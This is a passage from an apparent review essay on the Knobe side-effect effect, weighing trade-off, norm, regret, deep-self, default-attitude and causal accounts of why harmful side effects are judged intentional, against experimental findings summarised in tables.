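Someone who sticks to one interpretation will give the same answer to both cases. The usual pattern appears only if people use the first interpretation for harm and the second for help. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020) found evidence of this switch in four experiments, reported in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*. In the harm case, people took the question to be whether the agent acted intentionally, knowing that harm would follow. In the help case, they took it to be whether helping was itself the intentional action, or why the agent acted. These differences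 helped explain their answers. An earlier paper by the same researchers, based on surveys of about 1,500 people, reached a similar conclusion (University of Illinois, *The curious case of side effects*, 2019).

This explanation is better than the pragmatic account in one respect, because it doesn't require most people to say something they think is false. But it's hard to know whether people settle on an interpretation of the question before they judge the harm. They may judge the harm to be intentional first and then, when asked what the question meant, choose the interpretation that makes their answer correct.

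If the interpretation does come first, Laurent and colleagues doubt that the asymmetry reveals much about the concept of intentional action. That seems right, but whether the outcome is good or bad still matters, because it influences which question people answer. An experimenter who compares the two sets of answers would unknowingly be comparing answers to different questions.

Both ideas, two meanings and two questions, also apply most naturally to the word "intentionally", but people show similar asymmetries with "decided", "in favor of" and "opposed". McGuire (2014) notes in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect* that Knobe and Pettit use this as an objection to Nichols and Ulatowski. An ambiguity in "intentionally" can't explain the asymmetries for the other words, though it could still explain why the asymmetry for "intentionally" is larger.

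### Invented stories and real events

The wording of the stories may matter as much as the wording of the questions. Steadman and Adams complain that the help cases sound unnatural. It is hard to imagine a lieutenant learning that an order will save his soldiers and replying that he doesn't care what happens to them. Readers may wonder what is wrong with him, or suspect that he has something against his soldiers. If so, the help and harm cases differ in more than whether the side effect is good or bad.

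In the original stories, the chairman says the same thing about the harm and the help. Guglielmo and Malle changed what he says. When he regretted the harm, the share of people who said he brought it about intentionally fell to between 40% and 59%, depending on the version. When he welcomed the help, 56% said he brought it about intentionally. Changing his words can therefore almost close the gap between the two cases, but only if he is sorry about the harm and pleased about the help.

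McGuire argues more broadly that the effect may occur only in hypothetical stories. He relies on two sets of experiments, one by Feltz, Harris and Perez and the other by Wellen and Danks, in which participants judged side effects that really happened. When Wellen and Danks's participants judged what someone else had done, they called good and bad side effects equally intentional. When participants in either set judged their own actions, they called harmful side effects less intentional than helpful ones, which is the reverse of the usual effect.

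McGuire goes too far in thinking these results are fatal to the usual understanding of the effect. Researchers can't have a participant pollute a river or send soldiers to their deaths, so side effects in a laboratory have to be fairly trivial, and people may treat good and bad ones alike because neither matters much. To show that the invented setting is responsible, an experiment would need to compare a real event with a story about the same event, at the same stakes. The reversal for people's own actions has an obvious explanation too. People like to excuse themselves and take credit, and Wellen and Danks themselves regard the reversal as an instance of a general difference between how people judge their own behavior and other people's. The reversal does give Steadman and Adams some support, since it suggests that people use "not intentionally" as an excuse when they need one.

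The limited evidence from real events is a reason not to assume that the large gap in the chairman story carries over to everyday life. For stories, though, the main objection to the effect fails. Most people still say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally when they can condemn him in other ways, so they aren't merely trying to avoid excusing him. It is still unclear what they mean by "intentionally", but many seem to mean that he knew about the harm, went ahead and is responsible for it, so we can't conclude from their answer that they think he was trying to cause it.

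### Asking about one thing at a time

A survey that needs to know what the agent was trying to do should therefore not rely on "intentionally". Nor should it make people choose between "knowingly" and "intentionally", as Guglielmo and Malle did, or give one rating to a statement with several parts, as Lindauer and Southwood did. It would do better to ask everyone three separate questions:

1. Did the chairman know that the program would harm the environment?
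2. Was he trying to harm the environment, either for its own sake or as a way to get something else?
3. How responsible is he for the harm, and how much blame does he deserve?

A person can answer "yes" to the first question, "no" to the second and "completely" to the third without seeming to excuse anyone. It would help to show her all three questions before she answers any, so she knows she will be able to assign blame.

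No experiment described here used exactly these questions, but there is some evidence that asking them would help. In Knobe's comparison, the gap between harm and help was less than half as large for "intention" as for "intentionally". But it did not disappear, and people are also more willing to say that the chairman knew about harm than about help. Asking separate questions would at least show whether a person's moral judgment has affected what she thinks the agent knew, what she thinks he wanted, or only how she uses the word "intentionally".

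## Is moral badness what matters, or cost, rule-breaking and lack of care?

The chairman's harm to the environment is immoral, but it is also a cost of the extra profit, it breaks a rule that people expect companies to follow, and a decent person would mind causing it. Any of these features could lead readers to call the harm intentional. Researchers have tried to find out which one does by writing stories that separate them.

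### Costs

In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action: Philosophical and Experimental Issues*, Edouard Machery (2008) argues that the effect probably has nothing to do with morality. According to his trade-off hypothesis, people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to get the profit. They assume people take on costs intentionally, so they say he harmed the environment intentionally. Helping the environment isn't a cost, so they don't say he did that intentionally.

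The hypothesis easily explains why most people say that the chairperson in another story intentionally decreased sales in New Jersey. Lost sales are a cost, but they are not immoral. Cova notes that people did not blame her more for decreasing sales than they praised her for increasing them.

Machery tested the idea on 126 students with a story about Joe, who is thirsty and orders the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more, and in the other, that it comes in a commemorative cup. Joe answers that he doesn't care and just wants the biggest smoothie. Of the students who read about the dollar, 95% said he paid it intentionally, but only 45% of those who read about the cup said he got it intentionally. Most students thought his action was morally neutral (90% for the dollar and 81% for the cup).

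Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the 'Trade-off Hypothesis' Worth Trading For?*, object that paying the dollar is Joe's means of getting the smoothie rather than a side effect, and people unsurprisingly call a means intentional. The cup is a side effect, so the two versions differ in more than whether Joe gains or loses.

Machery anticipated this objection and replies that people call both the extra dollar and the harm to the environment intentional, and that the simplest explanation is that they see both as costs. But people also call means intentional when nothing is bad about them, as Lau and Reisenzein's participants usually did. Those answers need another explanation, which would probably also apply to the extra dollar.

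In Machery's second test, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and John can save them by switching it to a side track. In one version, this kills a workman on the side track, and 56% of students said that John caused the workman's death intentionally. In the other, it also saves a dog that John doesn't care about, and 23% said that he saved the dog intentionally. When other students judged whether John's behavior was appropriate, 81% approved of causing the death and 93% approved of saving the dog. Machery concluded that moral judgment can't explain why more students called the death intentional, because most students approved of John's behavior in both versions.

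Phelan and Sarkissian reply that something can be bad even when it is right to cause it. The workman's death is still bad, and Knobe's theory was about bad side effects, not inappropriate ones, so it predicts the same difference as the trade-off hypothesis. The versions also differ in that John says he is indifferent to the dog but doesn't say how he feels about the workman.

The trade-off hypothesis also leaves open who has to see the side effect as a cost. If it is enough for readers to see it that way, the hypothesis comes close to Knobe's view that readers respond to badness. If the agent has to, the chairman is a poor example, because he says he doesn't care about the environment.

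Responses to a story by Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow are evidence against the second version. A terrorist is glad to learn that someone has planted a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans. Then he finds out that his son is inside, so he reluctantly defuses the bomb, knowing that this will also save the Americans. Saving them is a cost to him, but when Cova tested the story, only 23% of people said he saved them intentionally. Revealing his position is also a cost to the German sniper, yet most participants denied that he revealed it intentionally.

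Phelan and Sarkissian tested both versions by giving each of 294 students one of four stories based on Knobe's lieutenant, who sends soldiers up a hill knowing that some will die. The hill is either vital to the campaign or worthless, because the enemy will retake it almost at once. The lieutenant says either that he cares about his soldiers more than anyone else does or that he doesn't care about them at all. The table gives the share of students who said he caused the deaths intentionally.

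| | Vital hill | Worthless hill |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant says he cares | 45% | 71% |
| Lieutenant says he doesn't care | 50% | 76% |

The story with the clearest trade-off has the lowest figure. In it, a lieutenant who cares about his soldiers gives up some of their lives for a vital hill. When the hill is worthless, there is hardly any benefit to trade the lives for, but the figures are 26 percentage points higher. Phelan and Sarkissian suspect that readers blame the lieutenant more for wasting lives.

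Mallon, in *Knobe versus Machery*, also found the usual asymmetry in stories that nobody could plausibly read as trade-offs. Seeing something as a cost may still influence people's answers in some cases, such as the New Jersey story, but it can't explain the effect in general.

### Broken rules

In *Norms and the Knobe effect*, Holton (2010) argues that you break a rule intentionally if you break it knowingly, but you follow it intentionally only if it guides you, so that you would have acted differently if the rule had been different. A driver who knowingly goes over the speed limit breaks it intentionally, even if the limit plays no part in her decision. A driver who stays under the limit because she is admiring the view doesn't follow it intentionally. The chairman is like the first driver in the harm case and like the second in the help case, where he does what a good company should do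 but would have started the program anyway.

The best evidence for this view is a story by Knobe about a law in Nazi Germany. The law's purpose is to identify people of certain races so that the authorities can send them to concentration camps. An executive wants to reorganize his company to increase profits. In one version, his vice-president warns him that the changes will violate the law's requirements, and in the other, he tells him that they will fulfill them. The executive doesn't care either way. Among people who read the first version, 81% said he intentionally violated the requirements, while only 30% of those who read the second said he intentionally fulfilled them.

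If readers called bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional, the figures should have been reversed, since almost everyone today thinks it was better to break this law than to obey it. Holton's account predicts the actual result, as long as readers have the law in mind and not the moral rule against helping the Nazis. This seems plausible, because the question was about the requirements of the law. If it had been about whether the executive intentionally helped the people the law was aimed at, readers might well have said "no", as they do about the chairman who helps the environment. Cova also cites work by Robinson, Stey and Alfano in which judgments of intentionality changed when the researchers made particular norms more or less noticeable.

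Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, found the asymmetry in adults even when the rule was an arbitrary convention. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, tested 54 German children aged four and five. In one of their stories, Anna wants to play with a mouse that shares a cage with a bunny. If she lets the mouse out, the bunny will get out too. For half of the children, the bunny's escape either makes a baby happy or frightens him. For the other half, the story takes place in Filla Land, where the rule is either that bunnies are supposed to run around the room or that they aren't. Anna says she doesn't care what happens and opens the cage.

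The experiment also corrected a fault in earlier studies of children. In a typical story, a boy brings a frog to a girl's house. If she likes frogs, he brings it "just for himself", and if she hates them, he brings it "anyway". The word "anyway" suggests that he thought about her feelings and ignored them, so the children may have responded to his disregard for her rather than to the badness of the side effect. Rakoczy and colleagues described the agent's attitude in the same words in the good and bad versions, and children still called the bad side effects intentional about half the time and the good ones less often.

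It made no detectable difference whether the bunny frightened the baby or broke a rule of Filla Land. But the main analysis had only 23 children in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Preschoolers may also think that breaking any rule is naughty, in which case the rules of Filla Land were partly moral to them.

Holton's account does not explain the New Jersey story, because no rule forbids a company from losing sales there. Cova points out another problem, that the account leaves out how the agent feels. Someone who breaks a rule with deep regret still breaks it knowingly, so on this account people should call her action intentional, but often they don't.

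### Regret

The woman who regrets making the children sad by filling in their pond is one example. On a 7-point scale, people gave an average of 3.2 for how intentionally she made them sad, compared with 5.8 for the chairman. Those are different stories, but Cova also reports that people judged the sadness much more intentional in a version where she doesn't care about the children. When the city planner feels terrible about the jobs his plan will eliminate, only 29% say he increased unemployment intentionally.

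Regret doesn't always have this effect. It made no reliable difference in the German stories about the minister and the sniper, and the lieutenant's concern for his soldiers lowered the figures by only five points. Phelan and Sarkissian think readers don't take the lieutenant at his word. If he sacrifices his soldiers for a worthless hill, he can't care about them much. If the hill is vital, readers may assume he cares even when he says he doesn't, because looking after his soldiers is part of his job. This is plausible, but the students only said whether he caused the deaths intentionally, not what they thought he felt.

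Regret also seems to matter less when the side effect isn't immoral. Hindriks notes that most people say an agent who minds losing sales still decreases them intentionally. If only cost or rule-breaking mattered, it would be hard to explain why regret changes people's answers about sad children but not about lost sales. The difference makes sense if regret over the children shows that the woman has the right moral attitude, and people consider that when deciding whether she acted intentionally.

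### Ignoring a reason against acting

Hindriks wants to explain the effect entirely by what is in the agent's mind. To call an action intentional, he argues, is to say something about the frame of mind in which the agent acted. What an observer thinks of the outcome is not part of that frame of mind, so it should not affect whether the action was intentional. He proposes that an agent brings about a side effect intentionally if three things are true:

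1. She expects her action to have the side effect.
2. She believes that the side effect is a reason not to act.
3. She doesn't care about it, and acts anyway.

Hindriks thinks the word "intentionally" is useful because blame and praise work differently. People deserve blame for ignoring a reason against acting, but they don't earn praise for ignoring a reason in favor of acting. "Intentionally" applies only to the first kind of indifference.

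Hindriks's proposal covers several of the difficult cases. The executive in Nazi Germany presumably knows that the law gives him a reason not to go ahead, whatever we think of the law, and he ignores it. The woman with the pond doesn't ignore the children's sadness, and the terrorist thinks carefully before saving the Americans. Hindriks needs a further rule for someone who regrets losing sales. He says that when nothing moral is at stake, a side effect counts as intentional if the agent dislikes it and accepts it.

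In *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, Cova tested whether readers attribute the right beliefs to the chairman. He gave 120 Americans either the harm or the help case and asked them to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, excluding people who did not regard the environmental effect as a side effect.

| Statement about the chairman | Harm case | Help case |
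|---|---|---|
| He intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| He thought this was a reason not to start the program | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| He thought this was a bad thing | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| He thought he should not do it | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| He thought it would make him blameworthy | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Readers were confident that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and equally confident that he did not see the harm as a reason against the program. Hindriks could reply that they misunderstood the statement about reasons. His proposal requires only that the chairman realizes "at some level" that the harm should make him pause, and readers may have taken the statement to mean that he gave the harm some weight, which he clearly didn't. But they also denied that he thought the harm was bad or thought he should avoid it. They were more willing to say that he expected to deserve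 blame for the harm than for the help, but the average rating for the harm was still below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

In a second experiment, with 100 people, Cova used an agent whose morality is the opposite of most readers'. Joe grew up in a racist family and believes that non-white people should die, but he is personally indifferent to them. He sees a runaway trolley heading for five white workmen and switches it to a side track to save them. In one version, this kills a black workman on the side track. In the other, it saves a black workman on the main track with the other five. By Joe's standards, saving the black workman is a reason not to use the switch, but killing him is not. If people judge by the agent's own view of his reasons, they should call saving the black workman more intentional than killing him.

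They did the opposite, with an average of 4.3 for the killing and 3.1 for the rescue on the same 7-point scale. Readers had understood Joe's views, since they were more willing to say he saw the rescue as a reason against using the switch. Cova adds that in a further study, hardly anyone who read about the Nazi law thought the executive saw breaking or obeying it as a reason not to reorganize. Hindriks's proposal therefore has trouble explaining even a case that seemed to support it.

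### The agent's deeper values

Chandra Sripada also explains the effect by what readers think is in the agent's mind, but points to lasting values instead of beliefs about reasons. In *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect* (2011), Sripada suggests that readers take "I don't care at all about harming the environment" as a sign that the chairman is against the environment in general. On this account, they call an outcome intentional if it fits that attitude, so they say he harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally.

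This account explains the Joe case, because killing a black man fits his racist values and saving one doesn't. It also explains why people deny that the terrorist saved the Americans intentionally and that the woman made the children sad intentionally. But it explains the New Jersey story poorly, since readers have no reason to think the chairperson is deeply hostile to sales in New Jersey.

To separate values from moral badness, Sripada gave 450 people stories in which a software company's new program either forces the company's neighbor to shut down or helps it. The neighbor is a charity that cleans up parks and streams, a chemical company that pollutes them, or a clinic that performs late-term abortions. The software company's chairman doesn't care what happens to the neighbor. People rated the harm as more intentional than the help, by 3.0 points on a 7-point scale for the charity, 2.0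 for the polluter and 2.1 for the clinic.

People on average thought it was slightly good that the polluter came to harm, but they still agreed that the chairman harmed it intentionally. So people can call a side effect intentional without thinking that the outcome is bad. However, they may still have considered it wrong to put a neighbor out of business without a second thought. The gap was also a point larger for the charity than for the polluter, so it seems to matter whether the victim deserves to be harmed.

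Sripada and Sara Konrath had looked for more direct evidence in the original chairman story. They asked 240 students about the chairman's values, how likely he was to do similar things in other situations, how moral he was and how bad the outcome was. They then compared statistical models of how these judgments might influence one another. In the models they settled on, whether students called the side effect intentional was influenced by their judgments of the chairman's values and of how likely he was to do similar things, but not by their judgments of how moral he was or how bad the outcome was.

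In *Deep trouble for the deep self* (2011), Rose, Livengood and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers. They pointed out that Sripada and Konrath had started from a model based on their own theory and tried only small changes to it. Rose and colleagues searched more thoroughly and found other models that fitted better. When they separately tested the part of Sripada and Konrath's model about the chairman's values, it fitted poorly. They concluded that the data count against Sripada's account.

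This reanalysis removes much of the support for the account but doesn't refute it. All these models are based on one set of answers to one story, and even the best-fitting model may have the order of the judgments wrong. New experiments are more informative, and Cova and Naar report in *Testing Sripada's Deep Self Model* that the account's predictions turned out false in theirs. Shepard, in *Normative Judgments, 'Deep Self' Judgments, and Intentional Action*, also finds that normative judgments still matter after taking into account what people think of the agent's dispositions.

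### What the reader cares about

Hindriks and Sripada both say that observers judge intentionality by the agent's attitudes. If they are right, two people who agree about the chairman's attitudes should agree about whether he acted intentionally, even if only one of them cares about the environment. *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared readers who cared about different things.

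In their first experiment, students in Chongqing picked the events they would care about most and least from a list of nine, then read a story about each. When they cared about the side effect, 55% said the agent intended it if it was bad, and 8% if it was good. When they hardly cared about it, the figures were 22% and 24%, so the asymmetry disappeared. But this experiment compared different stories. Students most often cared about losing their own job opportunities and least often about relations between two companies, and those stories may differ in other ways.

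The second experiment avoids this problem, because all 81 participants read the two chairman stories. They also ranked the nine events, which showed how much they cared about harm to the environment compared with the other eight.

| Concern for the environment | Participants | Said "yes" about harm | Said "yes" about help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| Moderate | 50 | 34% | 6% |
| High | 16 | 63% | 6% |

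The groups with low and high concern are very small, so their exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall trend for harm is statistically reliable. The figures for harm are lower than in other studies, perhaps because of the wording. In translation, a sample question about the side effect uses "intend" rather than "intentionally", and English speakers also say "yes" less often when the word is "intend".

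These results fit Harman's suggestion that people judge a side effect partly by their own attitude toward it, but they don't prove that the attitude directly influences the judgment. Students who care about the environment may see the chairman's indifference as more hostile, and so disagree with other students about what he is like.

The attitude doesn't have to be moral, either. Losing your own job opportunities is bad for you, but it doesn't necessarily mean anyone did wrong. Still, readers' concerns can't explain everything, since few people today care whether a company complied with a Nazi law.

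### Is "moral" the right word?

A moral explanation is too narrow if "moral" means that readers think the side effect is morally bad. People also show the asymmetry when the side effect is lost sales, or when it breaks a law that they are glad to see someone break. They say the chairman intentionally harmed the polluter, although they think the harm was slightly good. But cost, rule-breaking and lack of care each fail to explain some of the stories, so none of them can replace moral badness as the single explanation.

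In most of the stories, readers expect the agent to want to avoid the side effect. The expectation may come from morality, the law, an arbitrary convention, or just what people in that position usually want. Pettit and Knobe's idea of a default attitude is based on such expectations. Cova suggests that when expectations conflict, readers go by the most noticeable one, which is usually the moral one, though in the story about the Nazi law it is the legal one.

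This suggestion covers more of the cases than any of the simpler accounts, but partly because it is more flexible. Unless we find out beforehand which expectation readers will notice most, we can pick whichever one fits their answers. The suggestion also has trouble explaining the lieutenant stories, since it isn't obvious why readers would expect him to be more reluctant to lose his soldiers for a worthless hill than for a vital one.

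"Normative" is therefore a better word than "moral", as long as it includes expectations about what is merely usual. Morality still seems to be the most powerful source of these expectations. Relative to their answers about help, people are more willing to say that the chairman intentionally harmed a charity than that he intentionally harmed a polluter, and they seem to give more weight to regret when the harm is moral. But calling a side effect intentional doesn't imply disapproval. Someone who does so may think that breaking the rule was right, as most readers of the story about the Nazi law presumably do.

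## Could a reasonable way of reading minds produce the asymmetry?

Readers usually expect an agent to want to avoid a harmful side effect, but that alone doesn't explain why they call the harm intentional when he doesn't care about it. They may judge his attitude against this expectation, the expectation may affect what they think caused the harm, or they may learn something about his mind when he doesn't meet it. In each case, a careful and unbiased reader could give the usual answers about the chairman.

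These explanations differ on whether moral valence is only evidence about someone's mind or part of how people apply the word "intentional". The same question came up about "valuing".

### Measuring attitudes from a default

Knobe starts from the idea that people understand what happened by comparing it with what might have happened. Someone who sees a dented car thinks of the same car without the dent, not of the car levitating. Someone who reads the help case thinks of a chairman who would be glad to help the environment, and hardly considers that he might have tried to avoid helping it. On this view, moral judgment is one influence on which alternatives come to mind.

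In Knobe's account, readers decide whether an agent is "in favor of" an outcome by comparing his attitude with a default, the attitude they would expect an ordinary person to have. They place attitudes on a scale from strongly against the outcome to strongly for it, and the agent counts as in favor if his attitude is far enough above the default. Knobe compares this to a teacher who gives an A for any score at least 20 points above a default. She sets the default at 75% for an easy test and 65% for a hard one, so a score of 90% earns an A on the hard test but not on the easy one.

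Here is the model with invented numbers, on a scale from −10 to +10. The chairman doesn't care about the environment, so his attitude is 0 in both cases. An attitude counts as "in favor" if it is at least 3 points above the default.

| | Help case | Harm case |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman's attitude | 0 | 0 |
| Default attitude | +2 | −3 |
| Attitude needed to count as in favor | +5 | 0 |
| Result | Falls 5 points short | Just reaches it |

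This fits Pettit and Knobe's results for "in favor of", which people rejected in the help case and rated near the midpoint in the harm case.

The model extends to other words if each has its own margin. Suppose that "intentionally" requires an attitude only 1 point above the default. The chairman then needs +3 for helping, which he misses, and −2 for harming, which he clears. If "intended" requires 5 points, he needs +7 and +2, so he misses both but comes much closer in the harm case. People's answers follow this pattern. The model could also explain why regret often makes people deny that an agent acted intentionally, since an agent who regrets the harm could fall below −2. But the model explains less if we have to choose a new margin for every word after seeing how people use it.

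Blame plays no part in this. Readers can decide what attitude to expect toward harming the environment before they hear anything about the chairman. The badness of the harm changes the standard they compare him with, which makes it part of how they apply the concept. It doesn't change their estimate of his attitude, which they put at 0 in both cases. The word "tall" works similarly, since the same height can be tall for a child and short for an adult.

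### Blue flowers on the planet Zeik

If we inferred people's default attitudes from their answers about intentional action, the default model could fit almost any result. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, avoided this by measuring the attitudes and the answers separately. Participants recruited on the University of Göttingen campus read about Snoj, who lives on the planet Zeik and wants his tree to grow as high as possible. A salesman tells him that a fertilizer will also affect the flowers next to the tree. Snoj says he doesn't care and uses the fertilizer, and the flowers change as predicted.

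The side effect either broke a norm or conformed to it, and there were four kinds of norm:

- **Moral.** The flowers belong to Hork, who loves them, and the fertilizer either kills them or makes more of them grow.
- **Convention.** A rule allows only yellow flowers in gardens, and the fertilizer produces either blue or yellow ones.
- **Common practice.** There is no rule, but people on Zeik grow only yellow flowers in their gardens.
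- **Natural regularity.** All flowers on Zeik are yellow.

In the first experiment, 320 people rated whether Snoj brought about the side effect intentionally. Breaking the norm raised the ratings for the first three kinds but not for the natural regularity. Proft and colleagues then had new groups rate other things about the stories to see which ratings followed the same pattern.

The table shows the difference in average ratings, on a 7-point scale, between side effects that broke the norm and those that conformed to it. For intentional action, surprise and blame, a positive number means the rating was higher when the side effect broke the norm. For the other rows, it means the rating was higher when the side effect conformed. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically reliable.

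| What people rated | Moral | Convention | Common practice | Natural regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoj did it intentionally | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.3* |
| Snoj ought to buy the fertilizer | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5* | 0.7* |
| Others on Zeik would say he ought to | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| What Snoj did was surprising | 0.8* | 1.0 | 0.7* | 1.2 |
| Snoj is to blame | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.2* | −0.2* |
| The usual attitude on Zeik is positive | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.4* |

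Only ratings of the usual attitude, which is the default attitude in Knobe's model, differ reliably in exactly the same cases as ratings of intentional action. The people who rated this attitude knew only about the flowers and the norm, so Snoj's behavior can't have influenced them. The results for common practice also count against blame as the explanation, because people thought Snoj grew the blue flowers more intentionally than the yellow ones but hardly blamed him more.

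However, this argument depends on which differences were statistically reliable. Most of the follow-up ratings came from only 30 people per story, so a difference that wasn't statistically reliable could still be real. Even the difference between the natural regularity and the other norms is uncertain. If breaking each of the four kinds of norm affected judgments of intentional action equally, chance would produce differences at least as large as those in the first experiment about 5% of the time.

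The last experiment is more direct. Eighty participants read the story in which all flowers on Zeik are yellow and the fertilizer produces blue ones. Half also read that most people on Zeik would be reluctant about blue flowers, and the other half that most would be excited. The average rating for intentional action was 4.4 in the reluctant version and 3.2 in the excited one. Snoj's action and his indifference were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what participants learned about everyone else on Zeik. But if Snoj's neighbors don't want blue flowers, growing them also harms the neighbors slightly. Proft and colleagues acknowledge that the added sentence may have made participants blame Snoj more.

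They conclude that the default attitude doesn't have to come from morality. This makes the default model broader than Knobe's original version, which was mainly about moral judgments, and helps it account for cases where people show the asymmetry when only a convention is involved.

### What the harm depended on

*A simple definition of ‘intentionally’* (Quillien and German, 2021) proposes that people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that her attitude toward the outcome caused it. If Anne opens a window to let in sunlight, the sunlight comes in because she wanted it to. The attitude doesn't have to be a desire, since an outcome can also depend on how little someone wanted to avoid it. But the attitude must lead to the outcome in the ordinary way, through the agent's decision. Suppose a king's advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and they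 build one without asking him. His wish caused the bridge, but he didn't build it intentionally.

To apply this to the chairman, we need to know how people decide what caused something. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but we say the lightning caused it. Quillien and German explain this by the alternatives people imagine. We easily imagine the forest without the lightning, and then there is no fire. We seldom imagine it without oxygen, because air normally contains oxygen. In general, people prefer to imagine normal alternatives, where "normal" includes both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

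The chairman is abnormal in not caring about the environment, so people imagine a chairman who does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the profit is worth 5 points to this imagined chairman. If the program would harm the environment, his ordinary dislike of harming it takes away 8 points. If the program would help, his ordinary liking for helping adds 4. He starts the program if the total is above zero.

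| | Harm case | Help case |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent chairman | 5 + 0 = 5, starts it | 5 + 0 = 5, starts it |
| Chairman with an ordinary attitude | 5 − 8 = −3, rejects it | 5 + 4 = 9, starts it |
| Would an ordinary attitude have changed the outcome? | Yes | No |

If the chairman had felt an ordinary dislike of harming the environment, he would not have started the program, so the harm depended on his attitude. In the help case, an ordinary wish to help the environment would have changed nothing, because he already had enough reason to start the program. This is why it sounds natural to say that the environment was harmed because he didn't care about it, but strange to say that it was helped because he didn't care.

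On this account, moral valence affects how people apply the definition of "intentionally", because it influences which other attitudes they imagine the chairman having. It isn't part of the definition itself, which mentions only attitudes, causes and decisions. Nor is it evidence about the chairman's mind, since readers take him to be indifferent in both cases.

Knobe's model and this one differ on harms that an ordinary person would dislike but still accept. In Knobe's model, such a harm is intentional if the agent's attitude toward it is far enough above the default. Quillien and German's model also requires that the ordinary attitude would have been strong enough to change the decision. The stories about the lieutenant fit their model better. Ordinary concern for the soldiers would probably have stopped him from attacking a worthless hill but not a vital one, and people more often called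 the deaths intentional when the hill was worthless. The New Jersey story fits Knobe's model better. An ordinary chairperson would dislike losing sales there but would probably still start a program that raised profits overall, so her indifference probably didn't change the decision. Yet most people said that she decreased the sales intentionally.

### Do judgments of causes and intentions go together?

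Quillien and German first tested their definition on everyday behavior. One group rated how intentionally Anne did each of 19 things, such as sweating, interrupting her mother and watering her plants. Another group rated how much each depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings correlated almost perfectly, at .96.

They then gave each of 198 people one version of the chairman story. People rated from 1 to 9 whether his not caring about the environment caused it to be harmed (or helped), and then whether he harmed (or helped) it intentionally.

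| | Harm case | Help case |
|---|---|---|
| His not caring caused the outcome | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| He brought it about intentionally | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The definition predicts the asymmetry in judgments of causes, but this asymmetry is about a third smaller than the one in judgments of intentional action. People were also not very willing to deny that the chairman's indifference caused the help, though by this account it made no difference. Quillien and German acknowledge that we might have expected some asymmetry here even without their theory, because moral judgment affects many other judgments.

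People probably did not take the question about causes as another way of asking about intentions, because in an experiment about an office with brain implants, participants distinguished the two questions when a wish took effect without a decision. Each of the 263 participants read one of two versions. In the first, employees had to think a request for cooler air, and participants gave similar average ratings for whether the room got cooler because an employee wanted it to (5.2 out of 7) and whether the employee cooled it intentionally (5.3). In the second, the implants detected what employees wanted without any request. The average for the cause was still 4.6, but the average for intentional action fell to 3.2.

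Unlike Malle and Knobe's list of ingredients, the definition does not require the agent to have much belief that his action will work. In one story, a man wants to kill a woman and pulls the trigger of a rifle he thinks is unloaded, but it still holds a few bullets and she dies. Across this and two similar stories, people gave an average of only 2.2 for whether the agent believed his action would work, but 4.6 for whether he brought about the result intentionally and 4.9 for whether it happened because he wanted it. The experiment had only 66 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed its checks.

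In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien tested the account in cases where someone gets what she wants by luck. In three experiments with 12 conditions, average judgments of causes and intentions had a correlation of .98. None of the agents was indifferent to the outcome, so these experiments don't test the explanation of the chairman's case. But they can show whether badness matters when everyone knows what the agent wants.

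In one story, Joan wants to kill Bill. She pulls a lever that shoots an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and the arrow happens to take Bill's path and kills him. In another story, Sally wants to win a car on a game show. She presses a button, and a machine picks a ball at random from a container of mostly purple ones. She gets one of the few green balls and wins. On a 7-point scale, people gave an average of 6.0 for whether Joan killed Bill intentionally, but 2.7 for whether Sally won the car intentionally. They also agreed much more that Bill died because Joan wanted to kill him (5.4) than that Sally won because she wanted to (2.2).

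Both stories state what the woman wants, so readers didn't need to infer it from how bad the outcome was. If badness produced the difference, it must have done so some other way. But the stories also differ in ways besides morality, and Quillien does not insist that morality explains the difference.

One result doesn't fit the account. People were slightly more willing to say that Sally intentionally won the car than that she intentionally got the green ball, even though their judgments of whether her wishes caused these outcomes were the same. Something besides causal judgments must have influenced their answers, at least in this story.

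### What readers learn when someone breaks a norm

If a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a black gown, we don't conclude that he loves gowns, because everyone wears one there. If he wears the same gown in a café, he must have some reason of his own, such as wanting to look scholarly. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) use this example in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* to introduce their "rational scientist" view. A norm gives everyone a reason to follow it, so we learn little about someone who does. Someone who breaks it must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh the norm, so we change our view of what he is like.

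Bayes' rule, which also underlies inverse planning, shows how much a reader should learn. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 0.2 chance that a chairman is indifferent to the environment and a 0.8 chance that he cares about it. Then she finds out that he approved the program:

P(indifferent | approved) = P(approved | indifferent) × P(indifferent) ÷ P(approved)

An indifferent chairman would approve either program with probability 0.95, since both are profitable. A chairman who cares would approve the harmful program with probability 0.1 and the helpful one with probability 0.99. These numbers are invented too.

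| | Harm case | Help case |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent and approves | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| Cares and approves | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |
| Probability that he is indifferent | 0.19 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.70 | 0.19 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 0.19 |

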